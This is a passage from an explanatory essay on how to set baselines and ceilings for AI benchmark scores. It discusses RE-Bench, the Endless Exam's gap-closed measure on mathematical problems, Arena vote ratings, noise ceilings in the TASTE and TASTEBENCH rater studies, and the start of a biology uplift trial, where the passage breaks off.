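Cole and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly result from this filter, and that the results don't describe typical engineering work. They also note that filtering can disadvantage the models used for it, so they used four different models to limit this: Astra, Opus 5.5, Sol and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 wasn't among them, so the filter removed tasks on which its three closest rivals did well, but not those on which only Fable 5.2 would have done well. Some of its lead may come from this, although Fable 5.1 probably has some of the same strengths.

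### Ceilings that someone has reached

RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that METR released in 2024, has a firmer ceiling. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the starting program scores 0, and a reference solution that an expert spent much longer than eight hours developing scores 1. The ceiling is therefore attainable, but it isn't a maximum, because a solution that beats the reference scores above 1.

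METR also scored human experts on this scale, and they averaged 0.64 across 71 eight-hour attempts. An agent that scores 0.64 has therefore matched the average expert working for eight hours, which makes the score much easier to interpret than 54.6% on OWE-Bench.

METR later needed pass marks for the same tasks. In its DeepSeek report, it counted scores of 0.8 or more as successes across a larger collection of tasks that included RE-Bench. It conceded that this was too strict for some tasks, and the average expert attempt on RE-Bench would have failed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) instead sets the pass mark for each task at the average score of the experts who spent seven to nine hours on it.

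A pass rate doesn't need a ceiling, but it doesn't show how far above or below the pass mark a score falls. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which lists pass rates from METR's data, DeepSeek-V3 has 0%, although METR had found that it performed about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. Claude Opus 4.6 has 97%, so even a far better model could score only three percentage points higher.

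Reference solutions can also serve as ceilings for ordinary programming. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) collected 100 requests for changes to existing software, each with a working solution that scores 1, so no ceiling is an estimate. The untouched software scores 0. Pigott also chose tasks that were difficult for leading models. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on these tasks and 41.6% on OWE-Bench. The difference doesn't show that Pigott's tasks are easier, because some of OWE-Bench's ceilings may be impossible to reach.

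## The Endless Exam: proven bounds that may be out of reach

A proven bound can't be lower than the true maximum, as OWE-Bench's estimated engineering bounds might be, but it can be far above it. Zhang's Endless Exam, released in September 2026, measures progress towards proven bounds. It has 69 problems from 14 families, and the goal in most of the problems is to find a mathematical object that is as large as possible. As far as Zhang knows, nobody has found the optimum for any of the 69.

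In one family of problems, Schur colourings, the task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to N so that x, y and x + y never all have the same colour (x and y may be equal). With two colours, the largest possible N is 4. One can colour 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue, but then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. In the exam, the goal is to find the largest possible N with six, seven and eight colours.

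Two programs with separately written checks each verify that every answer obeys the rules and measure its size, which does not require knowing the optimum.

### Relative quality and gap closed

Zhang compares each answer with a reference construction. For 30 problems, the reference is a published record, which Zhang calls the published frontier. For the other 39, it is a baseline that Zhang's own algorithms produced, and mathematicians may have published better ones. If the answer has size a, the reference has size h and the proven bound is b, the two measures are

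relative quality = a / h

gap closed = ln(a/h) / ln(b/h)

For problems where smaller is better, Zhang inverts the ratios. Relative quality has no upper limit, so when larger is better, an answer twice the size of the reference scores 2. Gap closed applies the usual gap-closed formula to logarithms, with the reference at 0 and the bound at 1, and Zhang sets negative scores to 0. Invalid answers score 0 on both measures.

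The table gives results for three models with tools (they could run code and search the web for up to two hours per problem) and for GPT-6 Astra without tools. Gap closed covers only 64 problems, because the exam gives no proven bound for the other five.

| Model | Relative quality, published frontier (30) | Relative quality, Zhang's baselines (39) | Gap closed, published frontier (30) | Gap closed, Zhang's baselines (34) | Gap closed, all 64 |
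|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, tools | 0.998 | 1.76 | 0% | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tools | 0.985 | 2.43 | 0% | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tools | 0.961 | 1.37 | 0% | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0% | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Astra's 0.998 and its 6.3% cover different problems and, like its tool-free scores in the first section, are measured from different zero points, so they are consistent. With tools, Astra matched the published construction on 29 of the 30 problems and reached 95% of the published size on the other, so it closed none of the gap on any of them. The 6.3% comes entirely from the 34 problems with Zhang's baselines (34 × 11.8% / 64 = 6.3%).

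Models with web access could look up published constructions, so the 0.998 figure doesn't show that Astra could have found them itself. Where a baseline is weaker than the published record, mathematicians may have already closed part of the gap credited to Astra.

The size of the gap also varies greatly between problems. *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (Chen, Zhu and Long, October 2026) reports a colouring of the numbers up to 537 with six colours, one more than the record that had stood since 2000. This result has a relative quality of 1.002 and closes 0.15% of the gap to the exam's bound of 1,896. Another problem is to cover every triple of 24 elements with as few six-element blocks as possible. The best published answer uses 116 blocks and the proven lower bound is 112, so saving one block would close 25% of the gap. Astra, working without tools, used 117 blocks, which would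 score −24% if scores were not clipped.

### Bounds far above the optimum

For seven and eight colours, the exam's Schur bound comes from a general formula in which you multiply e (about 2.718) by k!, round down and subtract 1. Here k is the number of colours and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The next table compares this bound with the best known colourings.

| Colours | Best known N | Proven optimal? | Bound from the formula | Bound / best known |
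|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Yes | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 13 | Yes | 15 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 44 | Yes | 64 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 160 | Yes | 325 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 537 | No | 1,956 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1,696 | No | 13,699 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 5,372 | No | 109,600 | 20.4 |

With five colours, the bound is 325, about twice the true optimum of 160. Zhang's algorithms reach 121. A model that started from there and found the best possible colouring would close only ln(160/121)/ln(325/121), or 28%, of the gap. With seven or eight colours, nobody knows how much of the gap comes from a weak bound and how much from weak constructions.

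Zhang describes the bound as trivial for 20 of the 64 problems. In one of these, the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a 138 × 138 grid without choosing any three that form a corner (a point, a second point some distance along its row, and a third the same distance along its column). The bound is 138², or 19,044, the total number of points in the grid. The full grid contains corners, so a score of 100% is impossible.

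The exam's answer format can also put the bound out of reach. A trifference code is a set of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which any three strings have a position where all three symbols differ. For strings of length 64, Opus 5.5 with tools built a code of 531,441 strings, 27 times the baseline, and closed 20% of the gap. This is the largest code the format can express at that length, so no model can score higher on this problem.

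### Better proofs, higher scores

The score uses the proven bound as its maximum, so proving a tighter bound raises every positive score, even if nobody finds a better construction. One of the exam's bounds is easy to improve. The problem is to find a large set of points in a six-dimensional grid, with five positions along each axis, such that no three points are evenly spaced (counting wraps round at the edges). The best published set has 649 points, and the exam's bound is 7,497. The exam's bound for the five-dimensional version is 1,296. The six-dimensional grid consists of five five-dimensional slices, so the set can't have more than 5 × 1,296 = 6,480 points. With this bound, a set of 1,298 points, double the record, would score 30% instead of 28%.

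Other bounds have hardly moved. Hegde, Lott and colleagues (2026) write in *Refined upper bounds on Schur-like numbers* that nobody has substantially improved on Schur's original bound in over 100 years. The best bound they cite would lower the exam's ceiling for seven colours from 13,699 to about 12,860. Progress has been faster on kissing numbers, which count how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) attributes much of the narrowing of the gaps over the past 20 years to stronger proof methods. For 13 dimensions, it lists a best construction of 1,154 balls and an upper bound of 2,064, and the exam uses both figures.

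A proof can even close most of a gap that no construction could close. In 1941 Pál Turán asked for the largest share of all triples of points one can select without selecting all four triples of any four points. He found a way to select a share that approaches 5/9 (0.5556) as the number of points grows, and conjectured that this is the maximum. In *A New Upper Bound for the Turán Density of the Tetrahedron*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) lowered the proven upper bound from 0.5615 to 0.557789. They report that this closes about 62% of the gap to the conjectured value, on a scale where 0 is the old bound and 1 is Turán's 5/9.

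Progress can also be measured from the other side, with Turán's construction at 0 and the proven limit at 1. On that scale, a new construction that selected 0.556 of the triples would have scored 7% before this proof and 20% after it. If Turán was right, no such construction exists, every attempt would score 0, and the entire gap would be there only because no one has proved a tighter limit.

A conjectured optimum can serve as the ceiling. Zhang uses one for the five problems without proven bounds, which ask for sequences of +1s and −1s that resemble shifted copies of themselves as little as possible. Astra with tools closed 40% of the gap between the baselines and the conjectured target. Such a target may be much closer to the true optimum than a proven bound, but a better sequence could beat it.

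### Linear or logarithmic

Doubling the 649-point set closes 28% of the gap to the exam's bound of 7,497 only because Zhang uses logarithms. On a linear scale, it closes 9%:

linear: (1,298 − 649) / (7,497 − 649) = 9%

logarithmic: ln 2 / ln(7,497/649) = 28%

A second doubling, to 2,596 points, would close another 19% of the gap on the linear scale and another 28% on the logarithmic one. For any result between the reference and the bound, the logarithmic score is higher than the linear one, but the difference is small when the bound is close to the reference. For example, in a graph problem with a record of 364 vertices and a bound of 485, a graph with 400 vertices would score 30% on the linear scale and 33% on the logarithmic one.

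One argument for logarithms is that mathematicians often build large objects by combining small ones, which multiplies their sizes. In a related family, Astra combined two copies of a six-dimensional set of 112 points into a 12-dimensional set of 12,544 (112²) points. If the small set were 10% larger, the product would be 21% larger, whatever the original size. Percentage gains are therefore easier to compare across dimensions than numbers of points.

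Logarithms suit codes especially well because the amount of information a codeword can carry grows with the logarithm of the number of codewords. In the trifference problem, the baseline has 3⁹ strings, Opus 5.5's code has 3¹² and the bound is about 3^24.25. Opus 5.5 has therefore raised the exponent by 3 out of a possible 15.25, which closes about 20% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A linear scale would put the figure at about 0.0001%, making a 27-fold improvement look like almost no progress.

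The logarithmic score also stays the same when every size is multiplied by a constant k or raised to a power p:

ln(kaᵖ / khᵖ) / ln(kbᵖ / khᵖ) = p ln(a/h) / p ln(b/h) = ln(a/h) / ln(b/h)

Setting p = −1 turns times into speeds, so the choice between seconds and runs per hour no longer matters.

A linear scale suits problems where every unit is worth the same. If the graph is a plan for a computer network, each vertex is a machine, and 36 more machines are worth as much to a large network as to a small one. A logarithmic score can also make the remaining distance look short. In the problem with 649 points, a score of 50% means about 2,206 points, which is 29% of the bound.

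Using logarithms also limits how much one problem can affect an average. Zhang's overall score is the mean relative quality times 100, and Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 180 to 143. The trifference problem, where Opus 5.5 has a relative quality of 27 and Astra 9, accounts for 26 of those 37 points. Their gap-closed scores on the same problem are 20% and 13%, and the difference contributes only 0.1 points to Opus 5.5's overall gap-closed lead of 1.2.

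### Gaps in optimisation research

Researchers who write software for planning delivery routes or factory schedules also often have to judge solutions without knowing the optimum. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) describes two kinds of gap that they report. The primal gap is the distance between a solution's value and the optimum, divided by the larger of the two. When the optimum is unknown, researchers can substitute the best known solution, as *Solving the Aircraft Disassembly Scheduling Problem* (2026) does. The optimality gap compares the solution with a proven bound instead.

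*Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) gives a small example of how the bound can differ from the optimum. Any two of three items conflict, so a solver can choose only one. Solvers commonly compute a bound by allowing fractional quantities, which here permits half of each item, for a total of 1.5. A solver that has found the optimum of 1 is still a third below its bound.

The solver can tighten the bound by adding a cutting plane, a constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies. In this example, "at most one item in total" lowers the bound from 1.5 to 1 and closes the whole gap, while a weaker constraint that lowered it to 1.1 would close 80%. Researchers generally rate cutting planes by the gap closed, according to *How hard is learning to cut?* (2025). This can be a poor guide to how much work they save, because the search may get much shorter even if the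 bound doesn't move, or no shorter if it does.

Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, score a solver's whole run, so that finding good solutions early counts. If z is the cost of the best solution so far and z* is the best known cost, the gap at each moment is

(z − z*) / (z + z*)

and the score is the average gap over the time limit. The gap is 1 until the solver finds a valid solution, 0 when it matches the best known cost, and negative when it beats that cost.

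They tested how much such choices matter on 8,800 runs of route-planning software. Switching to a version of the primal gap that allows negative values did not reverse any of 60 comparisons between pairs of solvers. Updating the best known costs changed 54 of the 212 and removed every negative score, but it did not reverse any comparisons either. Clipping did more harm, reversing one of the 60 comparisons. It followed a solver competition's rule that solutions at least 10% worse than the best known one count as no solution, which gave 996 runs the worst possible score.

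### Adding a constant

The formula used by Rascoussier and colleagues gives the same result whether times are in minutes or seconds, but the result changes if a constant is added to every cost. Suppose a delivery route takes 110 minutes and the best known route takes 100. The gap is 10/210, or 4.8%. If the planners include the 60 minutes spent loading the van, the times become 170 and 160, and the gap falls to 10/330, or 3.0%, although the routes are the same. With a 150-minute route as the baseline, a gap-closed score would be 80% (40/50) with or without the loading time, which cancels out when the times are subtracted. Rascoussier and colleagues therefore ask researchers to declare any such change to the costs.

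Dividing by a range avoids the problem. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) gives two standard definitions of how far a solution falls short of the maximum. One divides the shortfall by the maximum, and the other divides it by the distance from the minimum to the maximum. Only the second stays the same when a constant is added to every value. It equals 1 minus a gap-closed score whose baseline is the worst possible value.

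Both of Zhang's measures change when a constant is added to the answers, and in one family the constant depends on how mathematicians write the answer. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every pair of symbols exactly once. The task is to find as many mutually orthogonal squares as possible. The best known answer is 2, and the proven upper bound is 8. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Luna found one square, for a relative quality of 0.5.

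Mathematicians can also write the squares as a table, with one column for the row number, one for the column number and one for the symbols in each square. This adds 2 to every count, so Luna's answer has three columns, the best known has four, and the relative quality of Luna's answer becomes 0.75. Finding a third square would close 29% of the logarithmic gap counted in squares, but 24% counted in columns. On a linear scale it would close 17% either way.

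## Human raters: Arena votes and the TASTE benchmark

Counting Latin squares in columns adds 2 to every answer, which changes the ratios between them. Ratings based on people's votes always have this problem, because their zero is set by convention. On Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the scale itself comes from the votes. In TASTE, a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals, researchers supply the answer key, and their rate of agreement with one another is used as the ceiling.

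### From votes to ratings

The research group LMSYS launched Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and a company now runs it. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number R. The chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

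in the form that Chemistry Arena's *Transparent & Open* gives for its own rankings. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so P is really an expected share of the points.

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76% and 400 points 91%. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the chance of winning. Arena multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, and calls this "purely cosmetic".

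The scale has no maximum either. A model that won every vote would need an infinite lead, and a stronger model can always appear above the current leader. A gap-closed score therefore has no natural ceiling here, although one can still compare differences between ratings. Rearranging the formula shows why:

log₁₀[P/(1 − P)] = (R_A − R_B)/400

This is the Rasch model from school testing, with a rival in place of the test question. If it fits the votes, a 50-point lead means the same win probability at the top of the table as at the bottom. The equal steps come from choosing log-odds as the unit.

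### A lead of 3.3%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states in its highlights that the top closed model led the top open-weight model (one that anyone can download) by 3.3% in March 2026. The main text gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,454 for GLM-5, a lead of 49 points, or 3.4%. Dividing the lead by the lower rating gives 3.4%, and dividing it by the higher one gives 3.3%.

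Neither percentage describes the models. If Arena added 2,000 to its fitted numbers instead of 1,000, the ratings would be 2,503 and 2,454, and the lead would be 2.0%. If it added nothing, they would be 503 and 454, and the lead would be 10.8%. In all three cases the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 wins 57% of the time. (A 48-point lead also gives 57%.)

The next table converts five of the leads in the AI Index. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

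| Lead | Points | Published percentage | Percentage with 1,000 added | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 73% |
| Closed over open, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 51% |
| Closed over open, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 57% |
| US over China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 51% |
| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 56% |

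The rating difference gives Opus 4.6 a 57% chance of winning against GLM-5, which is a modest but real preference. That figure counts a tie as half a win, so if a third of votes were ties, people would have chosen Opus 4.6 about 40% of the time and GLM-5 about 26%. A reader who sees only "3.3%" may wrongly think that the two models are almost identical, or that one gets 3.3% more answers right.

Percentages also distort trends, because the top ratings have risen. A 174-point lead was 15.2% of the open model's rating in 2023 but would be 12.0% of GLM-5's. Ratios of leads avoid this problem. Between May 2023 and March 2026, the closed models' lead shrank by 72%, from 174 points to 49, and this percentage would be the same if Arena added a constant to every rating or multiplied every rating by one. Measured as the win probability above 50%, the lead fell from 23 percentage points to 7, a reduction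 of 70%. The two reductions are similar because the formula that converts rating leads to win probabilities is nearly linear for small leads.

A smaller lead doesn't always mean the weaker model has caught up in ability. Two models that both answer a simple request perfectly should split the votes evenly, even if one is far better at hard problems.

### One number per model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single score and assumes that the scores alone determine how often one beats another. Under this assumption, if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A must beat C 76% of the time. Real preferences needn't follow this rule. One language model may write better code and another better stories, so their results will depend on the opponent and the request.

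When the rule fails, a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose models A and B split their head-to-head votes evenly, but A beats a weaker model C 80% of the time and B beats it 70% of the time. With votes on A and B alone, the two have equal ratings. If C is added and each pair receives the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings put A about 25 points ahead of B. That is more than the 22 points between the first and fourth companies in the AI Index's March 2026 ranking.

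The other main assumption is that each model stays the same. Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline. LMSYS switched to Bradley–Terry in 2023 because most AI models are fixed once released, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. But LMSYS noted that companies can change the models they host without notice.

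After the switch, LMSYS rated two versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap of 49 points, which is also the lead of the top closed model in 2026. People may have preferred the older version, but the gap could also have arisen because the older version left the site when the newer one arrived. Different visitors had therefore judged the two, and the older version had never faced the models that joined later. To test this, LMSYS put the older version back on the site. After 1,000 new votes, its win rate against other models was still strong, which suggests that changes in the voters or the pool of models did not explain the whole gap.

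### When the votes change

Arena's scale also moves when its operators change how they count votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that a filter for repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes in July 2025. That month the company also began giving less weight to battles between models that meet often, so that models with few votes would have a fair influence. This widened the error bars and produced more ties in the ranking.

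Arena made a larger change in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It had been turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles, and it began to count those votes. These battles start in the middle of a conversation and involve longer and harder requests, with more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It added a term for each bias to the formula to remove its effect.

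The new votes also contain no ties, because Arena discards battles in which the user skips the vote. This can widen the score gaps between models. In the earlier example, people chose one model 40% of the time, the other 26%, and neither the rest of the time. Counting ties as half a win, the lead is 49 points. If opinions stay the same but everyone who would have voted for a tie skips instead, the first model wins about 60% of the remaining votes and its lead grows to 74 points.

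Careless voting has the opposite effect. If 30% of voters choose at random, a true lead of 100 points shows up as 69 and a true lead of 400 as 226. No head-to-head lead could exceed 301 points, because even a perfect model would win only 85% of the votes. Careless voters therefore create a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is. Unlike random label errors in PGR, random votes don't cancel out when leads are compared, because ratings are not a linear function of win rates. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, which should widen the leads again if those votes were mostly random.

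Raters may also reward qualities that matter little to the ranking's readers. When Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The AI Index uses the adjusted ratings, so the 49-point lead it reports depends on a decision about which reasons for a vote should count.

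Companies can also influence the ratings. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that privately testing several variants of a model introduces selection effects. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Eleven points would be more than a fifth of the closed models' lead in March 2026, but would raise a model's expected win rate against an equally rated opponent only from 50% to 51.6%.

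Arena's ratings are still useful. A comparison made at one time, with the same voters and prompts, avoids most of these problems. Comparing a 2023 rating with a 2026 one is much riskier, since the voters, requests and rules have all changed.

### TASTE: researchers as the answer key

Some tasks have no answer key except expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The benchmark contains 92 such comparisons. Random guessing would get 50% right, and the best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, got 60%.

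Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged them. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion. Agreement therefore couldn't rise just because two people had persuaded each other. The table shows the results for proposals that answered the same question.

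| Judgements included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

The rise from 53% to 68% came from combining discussion with a filter for confidence. Across all judgements, agreement was slightly lower after discussion. The 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons, so its standard error is about 6 points even treating them as independent.

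To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores, so the better proposal should be clearer. They allowed pairs that answered different questions and limited each proposal to ten appearances. Agreement on the final set was 77%, but these were fairly easy comparisons, so the figure is weak evidence of how often safety researchers agree in general.

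The 1-to-5 scale could also drift. A score of 1 meant that a proposal was comparable to a typical language model's output, and a 5 meant that it was comparable to a full-time safety researcher's. As language models improve, the standard for a 1 will rise, so later raters may give the same proposal a lower score.

### How far up is 60%?

If the baseline is chance (50%), Fable 5's gap-closed score is its 10-point margin above chance divided by the distance from 50% to the ceiling. Baig and colleagues' figures support several possible ceilings.

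| Ceiling | Where it comes from | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Agreement with every label | 20% |
| 83% | Another researcher who scored both proposals (50 pairs) | 30% |
| 77% | One score per proposal, drawn at random from the other pair of researchers (85 pairs) | 37% |
| 68% | Strong-confidence judgements before the filter for a two-point difference | 56% |

The 68% ceiling is the least suitable because a ceiling has to describe the same questions as the score, and this one comes from a different, harder set of comparisons than the ones Fable 5 answered. The 77% and 83% ceilings both describe at least roughly the same questions as the score. The 77% ceiling covers more of the benchmark, but Baig and colleagues think it slightly underestimates agreement because the researchers who supplied the two scores may use the 1-to-5 scale differently.

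The small number of comparisons matters more than the choice between those two. Fable 5's 60% and the 77% each have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which gives the score of 37% a standard error of about 20 points. The true standard error is probably larger, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten comparisons.

Choosing the best of 19 models also makes a high score by luck more likely. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would have averaged about 60%. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it got 69% right on the 74 comparisons between proposals for different questions.

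If the 69% and the overall 60% use the same scoring, Fable 5 got about 4 of the other 18 comparisons right, well below chance. The proposals in those 18 pairs answered the same question, and the models tended to prefer whichever answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points across models. So the overall score seems to combine some skill with a consistent error in judging what the researchers valued.

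### Should the models discuss too?

One objection to comparing the models with the researchers is that only the researchers could discuss the proposals and revise their scores. Human agreement was clearly above chance only for confident judgements made after discussion. Before discussion, even the confident researchers agreed only 59% of the time, about the same as Fable 5's score, although the two figures come from different comparisons.

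The TASTE researchers replied that a good reasoning model should use extra thinking time more efficiently than a scripted conversation between copies of itself. They considered it more principled to vary how long a model thinks, and Fable 5 improved with more thinking. But they accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

That narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. In 17% of the disagreements Baig and colleagues analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second person can point out either problem. Thinking for longer might correct a misreading, but it can't supply a paper the researcher doesn't know about. A fairer test would score the judgements each researcher made before discussion against the final labels, and would also let models discuss.

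Neither side had much time or information. The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal alone and another four discussing it. With more time to read and check the literature, they might agree more often, which would raise the ceiling. However, 21% of disagreements arose because people weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, and more time wouldn't necessarily settle those.

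### What a perfect judge would score

A model could also beat the 77% without any flaw in the test, which is a problem for treating it as a ceiling. When two people disagree, at least one differs from what a well-informed consensus would say. Errors by either person therefore lower their agreement rate, whereas a perfect judge would lose marks only for errors in the labels.

A simple model gives the size of the difference. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

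agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% implies a q of about 0.87. A judge who always picked the better proposal would then match 87% of the labels, and Fable 5 would have closed 10/37, or 27%, of the gap. If the labels are more accurate than the judgements used to check them, which is plausible because only the labels had to be confident judgements, the maximum is higher. On this view, 77% is the human level and the maximum is between 87% and 100%.

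### The noise ceiling of an average

Many studies use the average of a panel's ratings as the answer key. Averaging cancels some of the raters' individual errors, so the average is more accurate than a typical rater, but some noise remains. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could achieve despite this noise.

Write the panel's average for an item as X = T + E, where T is what an unlimited number of similar raters would say on average and E is the leftover random error. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

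ρ = var(T) / var(X)

Researchers can't observe T, but they can estimate ρ by splitting the raters at random into two halves and calculating the correlation r between the halves' averages. The halves share T but have separate errors, so r is the reliability of half a panel. The full panel has half as much error variance, which gives

ρ = 2r / (1 + r)

Now take a perfect model that predicts T exactly. Its correlation with the panel's average is

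corr(T, X) = var(T) / [sd(T) × sd(X)] = sd(T) / sd(X) = √ρ

A model's correlation with the panel's average ratings can't exceed the square root of the panel's reliability unless the model can predict the raters' random errors. If the ratings from two halves of the panel correlate at 0.60, the full panel's reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is √0.75, or about 0.87. Someone who used the reliability itself as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that a model with a correlation of 0.80 had exceeded it.

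A model can therefore beat a typical rater and still be far from the ceiling. Suppose only a fifth of the variation in one person's ratings comes from T, so that their correlation with T is √0.2, or 0.45. The average of ten such people's ratings has a reliability of 0.71, so the ceiling is 0.85. Another rater's correlation with this average would be 0.45 × 0.85, or 0.38. A model with a correlation of 0.70 with T would reach 0.70 × 0.85, or 0.59, which is much better than the rater but well short of 0.85.

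### Plant-based burgers and a ceiling in doubtful units

*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026), a food-tasting benchmark with a name similar to TASTE, shows how this works with real raters. It uses more than 21,000 tastings of 215 plant-based foods. A model has to predict which of two products of the same type, such as two burgers, the panel found more similar to the animal version. The model's inputs include the ingredients, nutrition facts and a photograph.

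Individual tasters agreed very little, and two panellists ordered a pair of products the same way only 54.7% of the time. The median panellist agreed with the average of the other panellists on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model agreed with the panel average on 66.1%. The model's lead is well within the margin of error (60.4% to 71.6%), so the model was about as good as a typical taster.

Thomas and colleagues give the ceiling as 0.825, the "split-half reliability" of the panel's average, and say the useful range for models is 0.650 to 0.825. But 0.650 is an accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, while reliability is normally a correlation, for which guessing gives 0. They don't explain how they calculated 0.825, so it may not be on the same scale as the models' scores.

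If ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of r corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This lets us calculate the ceiling for each plausible meaning of 0.825. The last column gives the best model's gap-closed score, with guessing as the baseline.

| Meaning of 0.825 | Highest possible accuracy | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| The highest possible accuracy, as stated | 0.825 | 50% |
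| Reliability of the full panel | 0.86 | 44% |
| Correlation between two half-panels | 0.90 | 40% |
| Share of pairs that two half-panels put in the same order | 0.91 | 39% |

Under every reading except the first, the ceiling is higher than the stated one, so the model has closed less of the gap. Thomas and colleagues report low agreement between tasters, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.077 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If that is roughly the reliability of one taster, the ratings of two groups of 50 would correlate at about 0.81. Each product had at least 100 ratings, so 0.825 looks like a correlation between half-panels, and the ceiling is probably close to 0.90.

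The choice of human standard makes an even larger difference. The model scores 107% with the median panellist set at 1, but 40% with a noise ceiling of 0.90.

Thomas and colleagues also compare models with small groups of tasters, which requires no ceiling. The average of three tasters agreed with the rest of the panel on 68.5% of pairs, and the average of five on 72.5%. The best model scored 66.1% on the same pairs, which places it between one taster and three. This ranking would hold under any order-preserving change of scale, and a food company can use it directly to decide whether the model could replace an informal tasting by a few employees.

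## A biology uplift trial: one result as a ratio, a difference and a share

The TASTEBENCH comparison is between a model and tasters who do the same job. An uplift trial instead compares people who have access to a model with people who don't, to measure how much access improves their results. This improvement is called uplift. AI companies and governments use such trials to judge, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

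Anthropic ran a biology uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 and published the results in May 2025 in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

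Anthropic reported the scores and ratios in the table below. The other columns are calculated from the scores, and the last one also depends on an assumed expert score of 80%.

| Group | Average score | Difference | Ratio | Share of gap to full marks | Share of gap to an expert at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 | 23% | 31% |
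| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 | 51% | 69% |

Opus 4 therefore added 38 points, which multiplied the score by about 2.5 and closed half of the gap to full marks. If experts scored 60%, it would have closed 109% of the gap to their score.

All of these figures are quite uncertain. The size of the uncertainty depends on what ± means, which Anthropic doesn't explain. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, with nine people per group, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If it is the standard error of each average, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to more than 70 points.

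### Free marks and fatal mistakes

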